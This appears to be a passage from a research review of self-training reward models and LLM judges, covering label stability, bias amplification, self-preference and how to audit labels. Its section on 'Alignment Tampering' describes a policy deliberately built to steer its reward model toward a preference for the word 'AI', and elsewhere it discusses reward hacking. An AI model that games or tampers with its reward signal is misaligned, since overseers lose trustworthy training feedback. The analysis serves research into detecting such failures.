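*ConsistRM* uses the history of each pair to steady its labels. The judge compares the two responses eight times. Count a verdict for A as +1 and a verdict for B as −1. The new label is then

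sign(average of the eight current verdicts + average of the pair's past labels)

Suppose five of the eight verdicts now favour A, but the pair's two earlier labels both favoured B. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the current average is 0.25 and the past average is −1, so the label stays B. A simple majority vote would have switched it to A. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label and penalizes those that don't, with a small bonus for matching verdicts whose written explanations most closely resemble the others.

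This makes the labels slow to change. If all of a pair's past labels agree, even eight opposing verdicts only bring the sum to zero, and the pair gets no label in that round. A sudden change in the judge's verdicts therefore has little effect, but an early mistake is hard to undo, especially because training passes over the data only four times.

The following are average scores on five benchmarks, in percent:

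| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the current majority verdict | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Without the past labels, ConsistRM's average for the 8-billion-parameter model dropped to 70.4, slightly below the model's score before training. This is the most direct evidence that memory helps keep the loop stable. But the simpler method in the third row, which also has no memory, scored 71.7, and the scores have no error bars, so differences of about a point may not mean much.

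Label accuracy, measured against human labels, rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Some of that rise could come from disputed pairs losing their labels rather than getting the right ones. In a separate run, removing the pairs with wrong labels barely changed the average score (73.3 instead of 73.5), so wrong labels did little damage when they made up around a tenth of the data.

The researchers used human labels to choose the training pairs, although they describe the method as free of them. They dropped every pair on which the untrained model matched the human label in all eight attempts, which left about 12,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Someone with only unlabelled pairs could not make this selection. The starting label accuracy of 80% also looks surprisingly high given this filtering, if it refers to the remaining pairs.

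Part of the improvement is that the judge's verdicts are more consistent. On RewardBench, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 1.7 points in the ordinary test, but by 4.5 points when a verdict counted only if it was right with the two responses in either order. Agreement with human votes on PPE also rose, from 63.8% to 67.7% for the larger model, so consistency doesn't explain the whole gain. Training on human labels raised agreement to 65.4%.

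### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantee for repeated self-rewarding. In their setup, the reward for a response is log π(A), the log-probability that the current policy gives it, so there is no judge or trained reward model. In each round, the policy writes two responses to each of n prompts, and the next policy learns from the difference between their rewards while staying close to the current policy.

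If carried out exactly, such an update raises every response's probability to a fixed power greater than 1, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose a policy answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. If the power is 2, the share of "Canberra" rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the policy had started with "Sydney" at 60%, it would have become just as confident in the wrong answer.

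The main theorem concerns this kind of confidence. Let top(x) be the response to prompt x that the final policy considers most likely, and let T be the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which π(top(x)) is at most 1 − δ is, with high probability, no more than

1/(γ × δ × √n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting policy's probability for its own top response. It is large when the starting policy is unsure. The theorem makes four assumptions:

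- The policy can represent the exact solution of the update.
- The penalty for moving away from the current policy is weak, at most of the order of 1/√n.
- In every round and for every prompt, the top response has a probability of at least c, which is above zero.
- In every round and for every prompt, the log-probabilities of the top response and the runner-up differ by at least γ, also above zero.

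The term with κ shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, and that this explains why self-rewarding models improve quickly at first and then level off.

The assumptions undercut that conclusion. The minimum probability c applies to the starting policy too, so κ is at most 1/c, and the second term in the brackets cannot exceed the first. Running more rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. Since the theorem holds only up to constant factors, the bound is essentially the same after one round as after a hundred.

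The bound is also weak for long responses. If a policy gives each token of its top 128-token summary a probability of 0.9, the whole summary has a probability of about 1.4 in a million. Then 1/c is at least 700,000. With 32,000 prompts per round, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

Even a tight bound would not show that the policy gets better by human standards, because top(x) is the response the policy itself scores highest. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds make the policy consistent with itself and don't fit it to an outside preference. They defend the choice of reward by citing experiments in which raw log-probabilities beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Their defence is plausible where a model's most likely answer is usually correct.

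The theorem covers only rewards taken from the policy's own likelihoods. West-of-N uses a learned reward model, Yuan and colleagues use a prompted judge, and Chen and colleagues use the ratio of two policies' probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to any of them.

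## Does the method train in the scorer's own preferences?

The method trains in any preference that the scorer applies consistently. Picking the best and worst of 64 responses protects the labels against random noise, but it can't separate quality from other traits that raise the score. The practical effect is less certain because Pace and colleagues did not test their reward models for particular biases.

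The argument has five steps:

1. The teacher rewards a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as length.
2. The highest-scored of N responses therefore tends to be long as well as good, and the lowest-scored tends to be short as well as bad.
3. The stored pair records which response won, but not why.
4. Quality and length both predict the label, so the student learns to reward both.
5. Reinforcement learning then pays the policy for writing longer responses.

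### A teacher that also rewards length

The earlier model with normal noise can be extended to put numbers on this. The extension is again an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. Suppose that

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.6 × length + noise

where score, quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1, and quality and length are unrelated. The score then has a correlation of 0.6 with each.

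With N = 64, the best and worst scores differ by 4.7 standard deviations on average. The two responses therefore differ by 2.8 standard deviations in both quality and length. Label accuracy depends only on the correlation between score and quality, so it is still 99%. The preferred response is also longer in 99% of pairs.

Now suppose the student can observe quality and length and learns a weight for each. The noise is unrelated to both features, so it averages out over many pairs. Quality and length predict the labels equally well, so they get equal weights.

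| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two random responses | 70% | 75% |
| Picks the longer of two random responses | 70% | 75% |
| Picks the longer of two equally good responses | 77% | 100% |

The student is more accurate than its teacher, but it also follows the length preference more strictly. Training on more pairs can't raise its accuracy above 75%. Without the length preference, the same averaging would bring it to 100%. A reward model can therefore gain accuracy on human comparisons while absorbing its teacher's bias.

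### Keeping a bias and amplifying it

In this example, the student keeps the bias without amplifying it. The teacher gave length and quality equal weight, and so does the student. A different N would not change that ratio, since pairs from N = 2 teach the same two weights with more noise. The bias would be amplified only if something raised the weight on length relative to quality.

One possibility is that length is easier to learn. Suppose the student measures length exactly but judges quality from clues that have a correlation of only 0.7 with it, and misreads those clues in its own way. If it trains only on best-versus-worst pairs, then labels new pairs for a second student that makes fresh mistakes of its own, the results are as follows:

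| | Picks the better response | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 70% |
| First student | 63% | 81% |
| Second student | 57% | 89% |

If the second student misread the clues exactly as the first did, the bias would not change after one round.

A student can also pick up a preference that its teacher lacks if the policy's better responses happen to be longer. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, a student that relies on the same imperfect clues will give length about half as much weight as it gives those clues, even if the teacher rewards only quality and all its labels are correct.

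### Evidence from self-training

Researchers in image recognition call the first problem confirmation bias, where a model trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed that simple pseudo-labelling overfits to incorrect labels. They reduced the problem by blending training images and including a minimum number of human-labelled examples in each batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the bias gets worse as human labels become scarcer, and that better pseudo-labels help most early in training.

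The closest evidence for reward models comes from Chat Hard, the section of RewardBench with trick questions. He and colleagues report these scores for SSRM, in percent:

| | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| After training on some human labels | 36.0 | 40.8 | – |
| After round 1 of self-training | 37.1 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| After round 2 | 37.1 | 64.0 | 38.4 |
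| After round 3 | 35.7 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Trained on all human labels | 37.5 | 65.4 | – |

Nearly all of Gemma-2B's fall from 50.0 to 35.7 happened while the model was learning from human labels. Training on all the human labels gave almost the same score. The later self-training rounds moved the score by less than the standard error of about two points, so they neither reversed the fall nor noticeably added to it.

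PairRM is a better test because He and colleagues gave it no further human labels. It lost 10 points on Chat Hard over three rounds, about three times the standard error of the difference. He and colleagues attribute such losses to a trade-off between Chat and Chat Hard, but PairRM gained only 1.3 points on Chat, so the trade-off explains little of its loss.

Llama-3-8B showed the opposite result. Human labels lowered its score by 12 points, and self-training then raised it by 18. A larger model may be able to learn the finer distinctions in its confident labels. These results suggest that self-training can preserve or worsen a bias in a small model, but they don't show that it usually does.

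### Do judges prefer their own writing?

A model that grades text from itself or a close relative could also be biased in how it judges that text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with their sources hidden. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a judge would not be counted as biased for ranking its own answer highly when that answer was good.

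All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It stayed about the same when the scoring criteria were removed and shrank slightly when the models' names were revealed. Judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style, rather than the author's name. Physicians had not finished rating the answers, so the result compares judges only with one another.

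Models' preference for their own responses extends to responses from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare responses from each family, but no judge rated its own text. Judges supported responses from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families supported the same responses. The gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

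Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for same-family responses. On average, judges assigned tokens in those responses about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other families' responses. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the same-family effect in their statistical model shrank by 61%, although they caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found some self-preference even among the responses most predictable to a judge. It was clear on coding tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference) and barely present on health questions (1.03).

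In West-of-N, all 64 responses come from one policy, so the teacher can't favour one model's responses over another's. It could still favour the most predictable of the 64. A developer can check for this by comparing the log-probabilities that the likelihood filter already computes for the best and worst picks. If the best picks are consistently more probable, the teacher's preference for predictable text could be influencing the labels. Good answers may also be more predictable, so people would need to check some of the pairs to see whether the best picks are actually better.

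### When good responses carry a bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran the most direct experiment on best-versus-worst pairs in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

The policy wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses to each prompt became a preference pair. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected response did. When people chose the best and worst responses to 993 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%, so the pattern did not depend on GPT-4.1's preferences.

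A reward model trained on the pairs acquired a preference for the word "AI" that GPT-4.1, which had supplied the labels, did not have. Given two new responses with otherwise similar content, the reward model scored the one that mentioned "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose the version without the word in 79.4% of similar comparisons. After reinforcement learning, every response the policy wrote in the test mentioned "AI", up from 19%.

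Best-of-N sampling had a smaller effect, raising the share from 20% to 60% as N went from 1 to 16. Hahm and colleagues repeated this step with four outside reward models, all of which preferred responses without the word when the content was otherwise similar. The share still rose, because these reward models selected for quality and the policy had associated the word with quality.

The amplification depended on the link between mentioning "AI" and quality. The share of responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 11.0% to 33.2% when those responses were only slightly better than the others, but it did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good. Two other policies without the built-in link also mentioned "AI" more often after training against a reward model fitted to the biased pairs. One went from 10.0% to 21.4% and the other from 11.0% to 15.0%. In another test, mixing 5% of such pairs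 into ordinary preference data was enough to produce a biased reward model.

Hahm and colleagues built the policy to have this flaw and leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. Milder versions seem likely, since a policy's better responses could easily share a format or a tone. Best-versus-worst selection would then pair responses that have that feature with responses that lack it, even if the feature doesn't affect the teacher's scores.

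### How well do West-of-N's safeguards answer this?

Half of the student's training data consists of human comparisons, which should weaken the preferences it picks up from the teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher rewards length and quality equally. If people choose by quality alone and pick the better response about 72% of the time, the student gives length just under a quarter of the weight it gives quality, instead of equal weight. The best-versus-worst pairs are easy to fit and soon produce little gradient, so the human comparisons have more influence on the final weights.

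However, Pace and colleagues' teacher trained on the same human comparisons. If it learned to reward length because the annotators liked long answers, or because the longer answer was usually better in that data, the student will learn the same preference from the comparisons. Reusing them can therefore correct only mistakes that the teacher didn't learn from that data. New human comparisons of the current policy's responses would be a stronger safeguard.

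The separate raters can reveal only errors they don't share with the teacher. GPT-4 is the more independent of the two, but even judges from different companies can share preferences. Among Ansari and colleagues' eight judges, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can be more complete. On the Reddit summaries, the 128-token limit restricts how much a preference for length could matter.

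Pace and colleagues also saw no sign of reward hacking up to N = 64. The steady rise in agreement with GPT-4 is evidence against rare, huge errors. It is little help in detecting a steady preference for length, because label accuracy in the extended model rises from 70% to 99% with or without that preference.

### What the remedies can remove

Replacing the teacher removes errors that only the old teacher made. In Pace and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher and student were both T5 models trained on the same human data. A teacher from another model family would probably share fewer errors with the student, and Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that its family should also differ from the policy's. Such a teacher would not remove a preference that most models share.

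A developer who has identified a length bias can remove it by correcting the scores for length, as Chen and colleagues did with the DPO implicit reward. In the extended model, subtracting the length term raises the teacher's accuracy from 70% to 77% and leaves no length preference for the student to learn. The correction doesn't remove a preference for confident wording or bullet points. Subtracting all the credit for length also penalizes answers that are longer for a good reason.

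Constructed labels don't depend on the scorer's own scores, so they can contradict its preferences. A developer who suspects a bias toward length could build pairs in which the longer answer contains a mistake. Constructed pairs only correct biases that their labels contradict. If the preferred responses were usually longer, training on them would teach the length bias too.

Hahm and colleagues tested several general remedies. In one, they repeatedly collected new comparisons of the optimized policy's responses, added them to the old ones and retrained the reward model. By the fifth iteration this had largely suppressed the amplification, because both responses in most new pairs mentioned "AI", so the word no longer predicted the label. But the policy's win rate also rose more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the share of responses with the word to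 59% and 67% during reinforcement learning, but the win rates reached only 64% and 70%. Averaging the weights of several reward models gave a win rate above 90%, but every response mentioned "AI".

### Why agreement between rounds is not enough

Some self-training methods check whether a model's preferences stay the same from round to round. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for self-rewarding models that use the DPO implicit reward. In each round, the model writes five responses to a prompt, and both it and the previous round's model rank them. The current model's top and bottom choices form a preference pair.

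Let C be the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The policy then trains on

loss = C × loss(best over worst) + (1 − C) × loss(worst over best)

If the models agree on eight of the ten pairs that five responses can form, C is 0.8, and the policy trains as if each label had an 80% chance of being right. The idea is that near-ties change order from round to round, so frequent changes suggest unreliable labels. But CREAM uses one value of C for the whole round, so it softens every label equally and doesn't single out the doubtful ones.

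CREAM stabilized training. On five sets of questions with known answers, ordinary self-rewarding lowered a Llama 2 model's average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. A Llama 3 model's average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 80.7% with ordinary self-rewarding and to 83.4% with CREAM.

With CREAM, consistency rose much more than accuracy. Consistency (C) reached 0.92 in the second round, compared with 0.46 for ordinary self-rewarding, but the model's ranking accuracy was still at most 70%. The model agreed with its predecessor on nearly every pair, including many that both ranked incorrectly.

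The extended model shows how this can happen. Two scorers from successive rounds that reward length and quality equally, with independent noise, agree on 76% of random pairs, and each picks the better response 70% of the time. Two scorers that ignore length but have the same amount of noise also agree on 76% of pairs, but each picks the better response 82% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether the scorers reward length. Without noise, the first two scorers would agree on every pair but still pick the better response only 75% of the time.

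Checking the model against an external reward model provides information that the model's own earlier version lacks. When Wang, He and colleagues used an external reward model instead of the previous round's model in this check, the Llama 2 model did better on four of the five question sets after one round. For Llama 3, the external reward model helped on only two.

Consistency is still a useful way to compare judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often 13 judges changed their verdict when the two responses swapped places, and how far their verdicts were from forming a coherent ranking. More consistent judges also tended to be more accurate on benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. This makes sense if the judges differ mainly in how noisy they are. But a judge that always picked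 the longer response would score perfectly on both measures, so training a judge to be consistent could strengthen a bias like that one.

### How to audit the labels

People can detect a bias that the models share if they check the right pairs. A random sample of best-versus-worst pairs would be a poor choice because, in the extended model, people would find 99% of the labels correct and have no reason to suspect a bias.

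Pairs of random responses from the policy are more informative. The developer would have the scorer choose the better response in each pair, then compare its accuracy when it picks the longer one with its accuracy when it picks the shorter one. A scorer that ignores length should be equally accurate in both cases if length and quality are unrelated. The scorer in the extended model is right 65% of the time when it picks the longer response and 85% of the time when it picks the shorter one, because it picks a shorter response only when other evidence outweighs the length.

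If annotators identify the better response 80% of the time, this 20-point difference shrinks to about 12 points. With 300 pairs of each kind, the standard error would be about 4 points, so 600 comparisons would be enough to detect a bias this large. In Feng and colleagues' study, 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two responses from the same model. At that pace, 600 comparisons would take about 104 hours.

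Human verdicts can also be inconsistent or biased. On complex tasks, Feng and colleagues' human evaluators were inconsistent on about a third of pairs when the order was reversed. Showing each pair in both orders to different people would reduce the effect of position, but annotators who like long answers will still approve of the same bias in the scorer. Checking each response's claims against a reliable source would be slower but would not depend on which answer people find more appealing.
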